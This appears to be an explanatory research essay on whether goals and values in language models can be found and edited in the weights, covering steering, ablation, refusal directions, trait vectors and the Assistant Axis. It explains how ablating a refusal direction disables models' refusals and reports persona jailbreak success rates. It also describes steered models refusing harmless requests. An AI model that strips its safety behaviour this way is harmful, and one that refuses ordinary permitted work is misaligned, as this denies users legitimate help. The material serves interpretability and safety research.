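# Whether goals and values are localized enough in neural networks to be edited in the weights

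## What it would take for a value to be editable

A large language model is a neural network whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The network processes text, an algorithm measures how far the output is from the desired one, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Besides knowledge and skills, training gives a model dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations. For example, a model may be cautious, or it may be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with its users and flatters them at the expense of accuracy. Dispositions include what people call a model's goals, values and character traits.

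When developers discover a bad disposition in a finished model, they usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of better behavior. Fine-tuning may change any weight that helps produce the preferred outputs. With a weight edit, developers would instead find the part of the network that produces the unwanted behavior, calculate a change to that part, and leave everything else alone. Researchers have mostly used such edits to alter single facts, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Whether developers could edit out a disposition in the same way depends on how the network represents it and on what counts as editing it out.

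### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Weights stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers that the network computes while it processes one particular input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Every layer then adds to it twice, once from an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and once from an MLP block, which consists of many simple units called neurons:

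x̃ = x + Attention(x), and then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Any component can therefore influence any later one, even many layers away, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes as its starting assumption.

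The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons that can write to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, but a single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have had the chance to write to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. The individual coordinates also have no special meaning, because rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are lines in activation space along which some property varies, and for subspaces, which are all the combinations of a few directions.

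### How researchers find a direction

The most common method is to run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and subtract one set's average from the other's. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a direction that controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate direction, so they tested the candidates on separate prompts and kept the one that best switched refusal on and off while changing little else.

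Some theory supports this recipe. Researchers' labels may only roughly match the concept that a model actually uses. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proved that every linear readout (a weighted sum of the coordinates) that predicts the labels better than a constant guess must point at least partly the same way as the difference of means. Adding the difference therefore moves all of these readouts in the intended direction, and no other direction has a better worst case. The same group had already shown that neutralizing this one direction is necessary and sufficient to erase what a linear readout could recover about a two-way distinction. An MLP block is not linear, however, so it could in principle still pick up traces of the concept.

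### A worked example

Suppose a stream has only three dimensions and the trait is formality. Formality is an easy case because the contrast between a formal and a casual register looks nearly the same in medicine as in code (Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Let the average activation be (4, 5, 2) on formal prompts and (1, 1, 2) on casual ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector r = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For any activation x, the dot product r·x measures how far x lies along the formality direction. If x = (2, 1, 3), then r·x = 0.6×2 + 0.8×1 + 0×3 = 2.

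Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding the full difference to x gives (5, 5, 3), and the formality reading rises from 2 to 7. Ablation takes the component along the direction away:

x' = x − r(r·x)

With the numbers above, x' = (2, 1, 3) − 2×(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3), which has a formality reading of zero. The same operation maps both averages to (0.16, −0.12, 2), so a linear readout can no longer separate formal prompts from casual ones.

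In practice, researchers ablate at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism*, a 2026 study of unusual response modes in language models, removed one direction at all 80 layers because later layers could otherwise write it back. The study also repeated the operation with a random direction, to distinguish a specific effect from the general disturbance that any intervention causes. Ablating the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one run and 44 of 50 in another, but the behavior under study persisted. Ablating the fitted direction removed most of that behavior, with nine cases surviving in one run and five in the other.

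Steering and ablation leave the weights as they are, so anyone who runs the model without the extra step gets the old behavior back. A lasting version has to change the matrices that write to the stream. In an MLP block, each neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, which is a column of the block's output matrix W, as Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain. Take a block with two neurons, whose columns are (1, 3, 0) and (4, −3, 1). Their formality readings are 3 and 0. The edit

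W' = W − r(rᵀW)

applies the projection to each column, since rᵀW is simply the row of the columns' readings. It turns (1, 3, 0) into (−0.8, 0.6, 0) and leaves (4, −3, 1) unchanged. If the neurons' activations are 2 and 1, the original block writes (6, 3, 1) and the edited block writes (2.4, −1.8, 1), which is also what ablation makes of (6, 3, 1).

The embedding also writes to the stream, and the table includes one with the value (2, 1, 3). The two neurons respond only to the third coordinate, so their activations are 2 and 1 in every row, which keeps the arithmetic short.

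| | Embedding | Block's output | Stream after both | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (2, 1, 3) | (6, 3, 1) | (8, 4, 4) | 8 |
| Ablation while the model runs | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | (2.4, −1.8, 1) | (3.2, −2.4, 4) | 0 |
| Edit to embedding and block | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | (2.4, −1.8, 1) | (3.2, −2.4, 4) | 0 |
| Edit to the block only | (2, 1, 3) | (2.4, −1.8, 1) | (4.4, −0.8, 4) | 2 |

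Editing every matrix that writes to the stream gives the same result as ablating at every step, including in full-sized transformers. The edited embedding equals the ablated one, so the first block reads the same stream in both cases, computes the same activations and writes the same vector. The same is then true of each later block. Arditi and colleagues list what the edit has to cover: the token embeddings, the positional embeddings if the model has them, the output matrices of all attention and MLP blocks, and any output biases. The last row of the table shows an incomplete edit, which leaves two units of formality in the stream, where every later layer can read them.

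### Reading, steering and removing

Discussions of editing often conflate three claims about a disposition: that researchers can read it from a simple structure in the activations, that they can steer it through that structure, and that they can remove it from the weights. Evidence for one claim is weaker evidence for the others than it may seem.

Researchers usually detect a property with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. An accurate probe proves that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable signal may have no causal connection to the output at all. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this with a probe that detects truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model. The study split the probe into features using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations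 into many components of which few are active at once. It then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by their influence on the model's behavior, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites several domains in which researchers could decode a property but not steer with it, and a case in which steering worked although decoding did not.

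Successful steering is stronger evidence, because it shows that a direction can cause the behavior. But the model may produce the behavior by other means when nobody intervenes. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested this for sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Steering against a sycophancy direction cut the model's sycophancy score, as rated by a judge model, from 80.2 to 38.7. They then ran the same questions under two instructions, one asking for sycophancy and one for the opposite, and transplanted parts of the activations from the second run into the first. Transplanting only the component along the direction removed about 30% of the difference in the model's preference for sycophantic answers, transplanting everything else removed 49%, and transplanting the complete state removed 81%. Steering along the direction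 does change sycophancy, but most of what the instruction changed lay outside that direction. These figures come from one model and from sycophancy induced by an instruction, so the results could differ for a disposition instilled by training.

Removing a disposition requires still more. An edit suppresses a disposition if it stops the disposition from showing, and removes it only if nothing remains that a new context or a small intervention could bring back. In the formality example, the first neuron still has an activation of 2 after the edit whenever it had one before. Whatever computation detects that a formal answer is due remains intact and has lost only its usual output. A little further training might well reconnect the two.

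### Four tests of a surgical edit

Sam Marks's Alignment Forum post *turning off lights with model editing* describes a small example of an edit that partly worked. The researcher David Bau says in talks that his group could not get popular image generators to draw a normal bedroom with its lamps switched off, whatever prompt they tried. The group then took a different network, which produced only pictures of bedrooms, found a neuron that seemed to control the brightness of the lamps, and set its activation by hand. This turned the lamps off but did not change the light reflected from the walls, and about 20 other neurons turned out to control such subtler effects. In pictures with two lamps, both dimmed together, and the group found no neuron that controlled just one.

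A commenter on the post wrote that editing is exciting when it is "surgical". A surgical edit acts on the place where the network represents the concept, whereas gradient descent easily finds some change that produces the desired behavior but breaks performance everywhere else. Four tests cover most of what people want from a surgical edit. Three have counterparts in research on editing facts, where *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) sets out the standard measures.

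First, the edit has to work. For a fact, this means the model gives the new answer to the original question, which the field calls reliability. Conventional scoring can overstate reliability because, as *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) notes, it exposes the correct answer to the model as it generates. The paper adds a stricter test in which the model has to write the answer unaided. A disposition has no single correct answer, so researchers need to compare how often the behavior occurs over many prompts, with and without the edit, and against a random control.

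The edit also has to preserve the model's other abilities. Researchers who edit models' knowledge check that answers to unrelated questions stay the same (locality) and, increasingly, that scores on general benchmarks hold up. Some methods include this aim in the calculation of the edit itself. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of large models, describes an edit that suppresses an unwanted behavior by removing a difference-of-means direction. Unlike ordinary ablation, which only removes the direction, this edit also adds a correction at right angles to it, chosen to minimize the predicted effect on the rest of the model's behavior.

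The effect should also hold in new contexts. An edited fact should survive rephrasing (generalizability), and the model should be able to reason with it (portability). This test is harder for a disposition, because developers care most about situations they did not think to include when they looked for the direction. Marks speculates that edits might generalize better than fine-tuning. His reasoning is that an edit based on a correct account of the mechanism should work on a broad range of inputs, while fine-tuning guarantees the desired behavior only on inputs like those in the training data. He does not find this speculation especially compelling.

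Finally, the edit should last, but the standard measures for edited facts don't test this. Developers routinely train models further after release, as do users of open models, and this training could undo the edit. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Nadaf reports that a misaligned disposition survived all three weight edits he tried.

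### Few dimensions, many weights

A disposition is localized if a small share of the weights produces it and does little else. It is distributed if many components each contribute a little and also serve unrelated behavior. Finding a single direction that controls a disposition does not show that the disposition is localized.

One reason is that the reading along a direction is a sum. In the worked example, the stream's formality of 8 was 2 from the embedding plus 6 from one neuron. In a real model, thousands of neurons and attention heads may contribute to the sum. *SWEET* (2026), which uses weight edits to stop language models from relying on misleading cues, scores each neuron or head by projecting its output onto the direction. The list of contributors may be short or long, and its length can't be determined from the direction alone. Each contributor's activation also depends on weights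 upstream.

The projection edit also takes few numbers to describe but changes a very large number of weights. One vector specifies it completely, but in the model Nadaf studied, which has 48 layers and a stream of 5,120 dimensions, it has to be applied to 96 output matrices and the embedding. A direction in a real model has some component along practically every coordinate, so the edit changes nearly every number in those matrices.

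Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured how much of a model's machinery lies behind a trait that can be read along a single direction. They treated the model as a network of connections through which one component's output feeds another, and counted how many of the 260,956 connections before layer 15 were needed to reproduce that reading. For refusal, 699 connections (0.27%) were enough. For a sycophancy direction at the same layer, a set of complete paths from the input needed 16,451 connections (6.3%) to meet their standard of accuracy. Carrying the effect of sycophancy steering forward to the output took only 2,998, so steering can work through relatively few connections even when the model itself uses many to produce the trait. They caution that counts from differently constructed graphs are not directly comparable, and that the search returns one good set of connections among possibly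 many. Still, although a single direction can be used to control either trait, the machinery behind sycophancy seems to be much more extensive than the machinery behind refusal.

### The optimistic and the sceptical view

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made the optimistic case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They argue that if scientists could observe and modify everything in a human brain, an optimization algorithm could calculate the exact changes to the synapses needed to produce a desired change in behavior. AI developers have this kind of access to their models, while parents and teachers have to rely on example, reward and punishment. Developers can also reset a model after each trial, so they can run large numbers of experiments, find the most effective intervention, and check it in many simulated environments. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is much more pessimistic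 about the risks, quotes these passages in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* and accepts their factual premise that the developers of a language model can view every weight and activation and can run gradient descent on the weights.

Much of the optimistic case would survive even if dispositions were spread throughout the network, because gradient descent adjusts all the weights together without anyone having to know where a disposition is stored. Optimism about weight edits also requires that training store a disposition in a structure simple enough to find and change separately. The success of steering gives this premise some support. In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues, working with a maze-solving network, conjectured that simple additions to the activations could deeply modify a model's values.

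Sceptics reply that having access to a network's weights doesn't mean understanding what goes on in them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* describes a "huge gap" between the two and cites the slow pace of interpretability research as a reason to lower one's hopes. Byrnes makes a similar point by comparing an airplane with a language model. If an airplane tends to pitch left in low air pressure, its designers can probably explain why before long, but a satisfying explanation of why a language model outputs "apple" where one expected "banana" might take decades of work.

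Success in editing facts may not carry over to goals. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* imagines that developers erase everything a chatbot knows about where poisonous mushrooms grow. If the chatbot has a harmful goal, it would still have that goal after the erasure. It could persuade users that foraging is safe, or pick up the missing facts from a document pasted into the conversation. The article therefore urges researchers to work on editing goals themselves, but it also notes evidence that an edit can succeed at a place where the model does not store the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact is stored.

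A complete account of a model's mechanisms would settle many of these disputes. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued one for years by trying to decompose networks into understandable components. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted substantially over the past year towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations and tracing the causes of misbehavior. Developers who want to edit a disposition in the near future will probably have to do so with only a partial understanding of the model's mechanisms.

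## Refusal: one direction or several

Refusal is convenient to study because developers train almost every chat model to turn down harmful requests, a model either answers a request or declines it, and most refusals contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" that a program can count. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues examined refusal in 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that was both necessary and sufficient for refusal, since ablating it disabled the model's ability to refuse harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. When they added the direction in Google's Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model replied that yoga could be dangerous and declined to list any. Some of the models had learned to refuse from example answers and others from preferences between answers,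 so the finding does not depend on one method of safety training.

Much later work builds on this result, mostly by qualifying it. A direction can be sufficient for refusal even if others can also cause it, and necessary even if refusal also depends on others. The direction's meaning is also ambiguous because it comes from comparing harmful requests, which the models refuse, with harmless ones, which they answer. It could therefore represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two.

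### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for other directions that control refusal. They kept the model's weights fixed and searched for a direction with gradient descent instead of averaging activations. The search favored directions that caused refusal when added and stopped it when ablated, and it penalized directions whose ablation changed the answers to harmless requests. This penalty matters because ablating the difference-of-means direction has side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, it lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating the optimized direction lowered the score only to 56.7, so some of the damage came from the choice of direction and not from the loss of refusal.

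They then searched for whole regions of directions, called cones. They defined a cone as all the weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. For example, the cone built from (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) but not (0.6, −0.8, 0). They excluded negative weights because subtracting a refusal direction could work against the others. In all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions control refusal. But the effect weakens as dimensions are added, and many directions sampled from the larger cones work poorly, especially in small models. Five is therefore better understood as roughly where the search stopped working well than as a count of separate mechanisms.

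Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers, because those layers compute new activations from what remains in the residual stream. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if ablating either one left the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this criterion, although each additional one had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together had a larger effect than ablating one, while combining difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no improvement.

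This is good evidence that more than one mechanism contributes to refusal. However, the search used the same target answers for every direction, and those answers came from a model steered with the original direction, so the mechanisms may be less distinct than they look. The search could also find directions that the model never uses in normal operation. To check this, the researchers showed that changing the text of a prompt can weaken one of the independent directions, so ordinary inputs can at least affect it.

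### Eleven kinds of refusal

These experiments all concerned harmful requests, but chat models also decline requests that are too vague to answer, that call for abilities the model lacks, or that treat the model as a person with a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They computed a difference-of-means direction for each kind and compared the directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two unit vectors, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

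In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees. Sampling error can't explain differences this large, since directions computed from separate samples of the same kind of refusal had similarities of about 0.95 or more. The directions also formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for missing abilities and unclear requests.

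Steering made these differences almost disappear. Joad and colleagues used 200 test prompts, half of which a model should refuse, and chose them so that the unsteered model was right about exactly half of each group. Adding almost any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, until the model refused nearly everything. Overall accuracy stayed close to 50%, so the steered models refused more without getting better at deciding what to refuse. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B-Chat, which hardly changed the refusal rate.

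The wording of the refusals did change. When Gemma was steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all of its refusals were justified by what an AI can't do. When it was steered along the direction for professional advice, they all cited safety or ethics. The pattern was less consistent in Llama 3 8B, where no direction for a non-safety kind of refusal produced the same type of justification in more than 60% of cases.

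Ablation showed that the directions are not interchangeable. Removing the safety direction suppressed refusals on safety grounds but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the other kinds. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal much more broadly.

A simple example shows how these findings can all be true. Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates. The first determines whether the model refuses, the second adds talk of harm, and the third adds talk of what an AI can't do. The direction for safety refusals is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for capability refusals (1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.5, in the middle of the observed range. Adding either one raises the first coordinate by 1, so both increase refusals equally and differ only in the wording they produce.

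Now take a capability refusal with the activation (1, 0, 1) and ablate a direction from it:

| Direction ablated | What remains of (1, 0, 1) | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Safety, (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| Average of the two, (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

Ablating the safety direction removes only half of the push towards a capability refusal, which lies only partly along that direction. Ablating the average of the safety and capability directions, which captures what they have in common, removes the push completely.

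Joad and colleagues found a structure much like this with sparse autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they listed the features that were more often active when the model correctly refused a prompt than when it correctly answered one. A few features recurred across the kinds, but many were specific to one or a few kinds, such as features for legal disclaimers or for replies that express confusion. Steering with ten of the listed features reproduced the joint rise in refusals of harmful and harmless prompts, while random features had much weaker effects. They looked only at the point just before the model's answer begins, so they could have missed differences in how the model arrives at a refusal.

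### How much do different refusals share?

Estimates of the overlap depend heavily on the prompts. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and format. Each set had one prompt about something fictional or unknowable, one about something real but sensitive, and a counterpart to each that the model could properly answer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, at the layer where they were most similar.

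In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests in Qwen3-4B, using prompt pairs that differed only in the phrase that gave the model a reason to decline. The similarities between the most effective directions for the three types were much lower, at 0.09 to 0.19. Two random directions in the model's residual stream would typically score about 0.02, so there is still some overlap.

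The two groups selected prompts differently, which may explain much of this gap. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused the prompts they should refuse and answered the others, so the two kinds of prompts always differed in whether the model refused. Itai and colleagues did not select for the model's behavior, and Qwen3-4B answered some questions it should not have. Their directions may therefore contain more of the reason for refusing and less of the refusal itself.

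Even a small overlap can matter for an edit. Itai and colleagues found that steering along the harm direction also changed how the model handled ambiguous questions and gaps in its knowledge. In one example, they asked who played a certain film character. The model at first did not recall the character, but when they subtracted the harm direction, it answered with an invented actress. Steering along random directions had no such effect. An edit meant to make a model refuse fewer safe requests could thus make it more likely to fabricate facts, and developers who tested only its safety behavior would not notice.

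Son and colleagues conclude that models "commit" to refusing first and specify the reason afterwards, because the signals that distinguish the two kinds of refusal diverge sharply only in the last layers. But a model presumably has to detect some problem with a request before it can refuse for that reason. They took their measurements at the final token of the prompt, and the model could have worked out the reason at an earlier token. The divergence in the last layers may mostly reflect preparation for wording the reply.

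### Judging harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of such an earlier judgment. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with a few formatting tokens that lead into the model's reply. The informative cases were the model's mistakes. When the model accepted a harmful request, the activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for other accepted requests. When it refused a harmless request, the activations resembled those for other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and those for other refused requests at the end of the prompt.

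Steering along a direction from either position can make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each instruction, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Because the harmfulness direction produced a word of agreement here, it can't simply be a push towards words of refusal.

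A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would mean declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting the words models use to refuse.

A later attempt to repeat the steering result had mixed success. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's replies by steering along a harm direction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an initial effect of 23% disappeared in a retest with steering of matched size and a random control. The evidence that models represent harm separately is therefore broader than the evidence that this direction controls their judgment.

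If a model's judgment that a request is harmful is separate from its refusal, an edit may remove the refusal and leave the judgment. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests had little effect on their internal signal of harmfulness. In Qwen2, a detector based on this signal correctly classified 75% of harmful prompts that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognize unsafe content.

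Reblitz-Richardson traced a moral subspace and the refusal direction through the training of OLMo-3-7B, using intermediate versions released by its developer. The moral subspace, which has three dimensions and distinguishes moral from neutral text, formed while the model was learning to predict text, before any safety training. At that stage, the refusal direction had only a weak precursor, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the final direction. Later fine-tuning rotated the moral subspace once, by about 40 degrees, and then changed it little. When he ablated the final refusal direction, the model's accuracy on moral judgments fell only from 0.75 to 0.73.

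In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, ablating refusal reduced accuracy on moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.604, while random ablations left it at about 0.747. In experiments that transplanted activations between matched requests, Llama's refusals also depended on a much broader range of moral content than OLMo's. An edit that removes refusal without damaging moral judgment in one model can therefore damage it in another. Training may also affect how separate the two are, since *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions to make safety training more robust.

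An ordinary chat model has to decide whether to refuse by the time its reply begins, but a model that reasons at length before answering could decide at any point in its chain of thought, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) points out. When Reblitz-Richardson placed incriminating analysis at the start of the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the model refused all seven harmless requests he tried. Steering can still work in such models, since Itai and colleagues obtained nearly the same pattern of effects in Qwen3-4B with reasoning on and off. But a direction taken from the end of the prompt may capture only the model's initial leaning toward refusing or complying.

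### Is refusal a value?

Refusal is clearly a disposition, but less clearly a value. A value should influence many kinds of behavior, such as the advice a model gives or the means it chooses for a task. The refusal direction mostly controls whether the model declines and, to some extent, how it words the reply.

The judgment of harm looks like a better candidate for a value, but recognizing harm is not the same as being disposed to avoid it, since a person can know that an act is harmful and help with it anyway. On this view, the connection between judgment and conduct is what deserves to be called a value. Ablating refusal cuts one such connection but may leave others intact. A model that no longer declines harmful requests might still warn the user or give deliberately weak help. Tests of moral judgment can't show whether these other connections remain, because they measure the model's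 verdicts rather than its actions.

Refusal shows that training can make an important behavior depend on a structure simple enough to find with a few dozen pairs of prompts, which is encouraging for editing deeper dispositions. But refusal is probably an unusually easy case. Researchers can easily collect requests that do and do not trigger it, and in OLMo, at least, training added it late and largely separately from what the model already understood about morality. A goal that develops throughout training and leads to different actions in different situations may have none of these advantages. In the one direct comparison, by Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, even sycophancy involved far more of the network than refusal did.

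Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions can vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. Different judgments of harm apparently lead to a similar response, which makes the response easier to edit than the judgments. Developers who wanted to remove a harmful goal would face the harder task of editing what produces the behavior. If they found only the direction for the goal's most visible expression, the edited model could stop expressing the goal in that way but still pursue it in others.

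## Character traits, personas and stated values

A character trait such as warmth or dishonesty can affect everything a model writes, whereas refusal appears in one kind of reply, so traits are closer to what people usually mean by values. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation. A blunt reply would be to practice the slides and stop overthinking, while a warmer one would offer sympathy before recommending a practice run. The advice is nearly the same but the warmth differs, and a trait vector is an attempt to isolate that kind of difference.

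### How researchers make a trait vector

The method is again a difference of means, but both sets of activations now come from the model answering the same questions under opposite instructions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 240 traits in three open chat models (Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B), following a procedure that Runjin Chen and colleagues had published the year before. For each trait, another language model wrote five pairs of instructions. In one pair for impoliteness, the first instruction is to be harsh and the second is to stay respectful even when giving a true opinion.

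A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the trait. The researchers kept a trait only if opposite instructions produced scores at least 50 points apart in ten or more cases. They then averaged the residual stream over all tokens in the replies, and subtracted the average for replies without the trait from the average for replies with it.

The topics of the questions largely cancel out in the subtraction, but other differences between the two sets may not. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, ran into this problem with the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They compared two ways of collecting activations. In one, the model answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a statement such as "I like to see the best in others" described it. In the other,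 the model's reply was the statement itself.

Linear probes trained on the yes-or-no activations perfectly separated each trait from its opposite at every layer of all 14 models. But mean-difference vectors made from those activations had the strongest effect on open-ended answers in only 1.2% of comparisons, compared with 89.5% for vectors made from the written-out statements. The probes had probably learned to tell "yes" from "no", a difference that is easy to detect but of little use for changing a personality.

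### How many dimensions a character has

Lu and colleagues also made vectors for whole characters. They listed 275 roles, from engineer and gamer to ghost and hive, and had each model answer 240 questions under five instructions per role. Each role's vector was the average activation over the replies that were sufficiently in character. They then applied principal component analysis to these vectors, which finds the direction along which they differ most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining difference, and so on.

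Four components explained 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. For the trait vectors, the numbers were four, four and seven. But in 18,777 replies from ordinary chats, the components of this "persona space" explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the activations.

The 70% figure is encouraging for anyone who hopes to edit a character, because hundreds of very different characters could have differed along hundreds of the thousands of dimensions in each model's residual stream. But some of this simplicity comes from the method, since averaging over up to 1,200 replies removes most of what is particular to any one of them. The other 30% of the variance is spread over hundreds of smaller components, and a trait that matters only in rare situations could easily lie there. A willingness to deceive an auditor, for example, would contribute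 very little to the difference between a pirate and an engineer.

In ordinary chat, between two thirds and four fifths of the variation lies outside persona space and probably reflects the content and syntax of the replies, so an edit confined to persona space would leave most of the variation intact. But the share inside is still large, given that nearly all of these replies come from the same default character. Requests for a poem and for a spreadsheet formula presumably move a model along some of the same directions that separate a bard from an analyst. If so, erasing those directions would affect ordinary work as well as character.

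The directions seem to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma's base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no assistant training. They gave it replies that the chat model had written. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. The test covered only one model, which processed replies written in character but did not generate them. Still, if the result holds generally, later training mostly selects among characters that a model can already represent, which is also a common explanation of how narrow training can bring out a misaligned persona. Removing such a persona from the weights might then also impair the model's ability to understand or write about similar people.

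### The Assistant Axis

The largest component was much the same in all three models. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The models' default character was very near the evaluators' end of this component, but somewhere in the middle of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all fully played roles.

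Steering away from the assistant persona made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was assigned the role of a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

Steering towards the assistant made the models harder to manipulate. The researchers used 1,100 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around safety training) that told a model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without steering, these succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, whereas the same requests without a jailbreak drew harmful replies at most 4.5% of the time. Steering significantly reduced the harmful replies, and the models usually gave a harmless answer instead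 of refusing. For example, when Llama was steered while playing an eco-extremist, it suggested boycotts instead of vandalism.

The axis measures distance from the assistant, not harmfulness. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful replies after playing the demon. Across all roles, a model's position on the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful replies in the next turn. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful replies, so the axis is more useful for keeping a model in that safe region than for finding what is wrong with a model outside it.

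### Clamping activations to a normal range

Lu and colleagues turned this into a safeguard called activation capping. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every activation, but capping intervenes only when the reading along the axis falls below a limit τ:

h' = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

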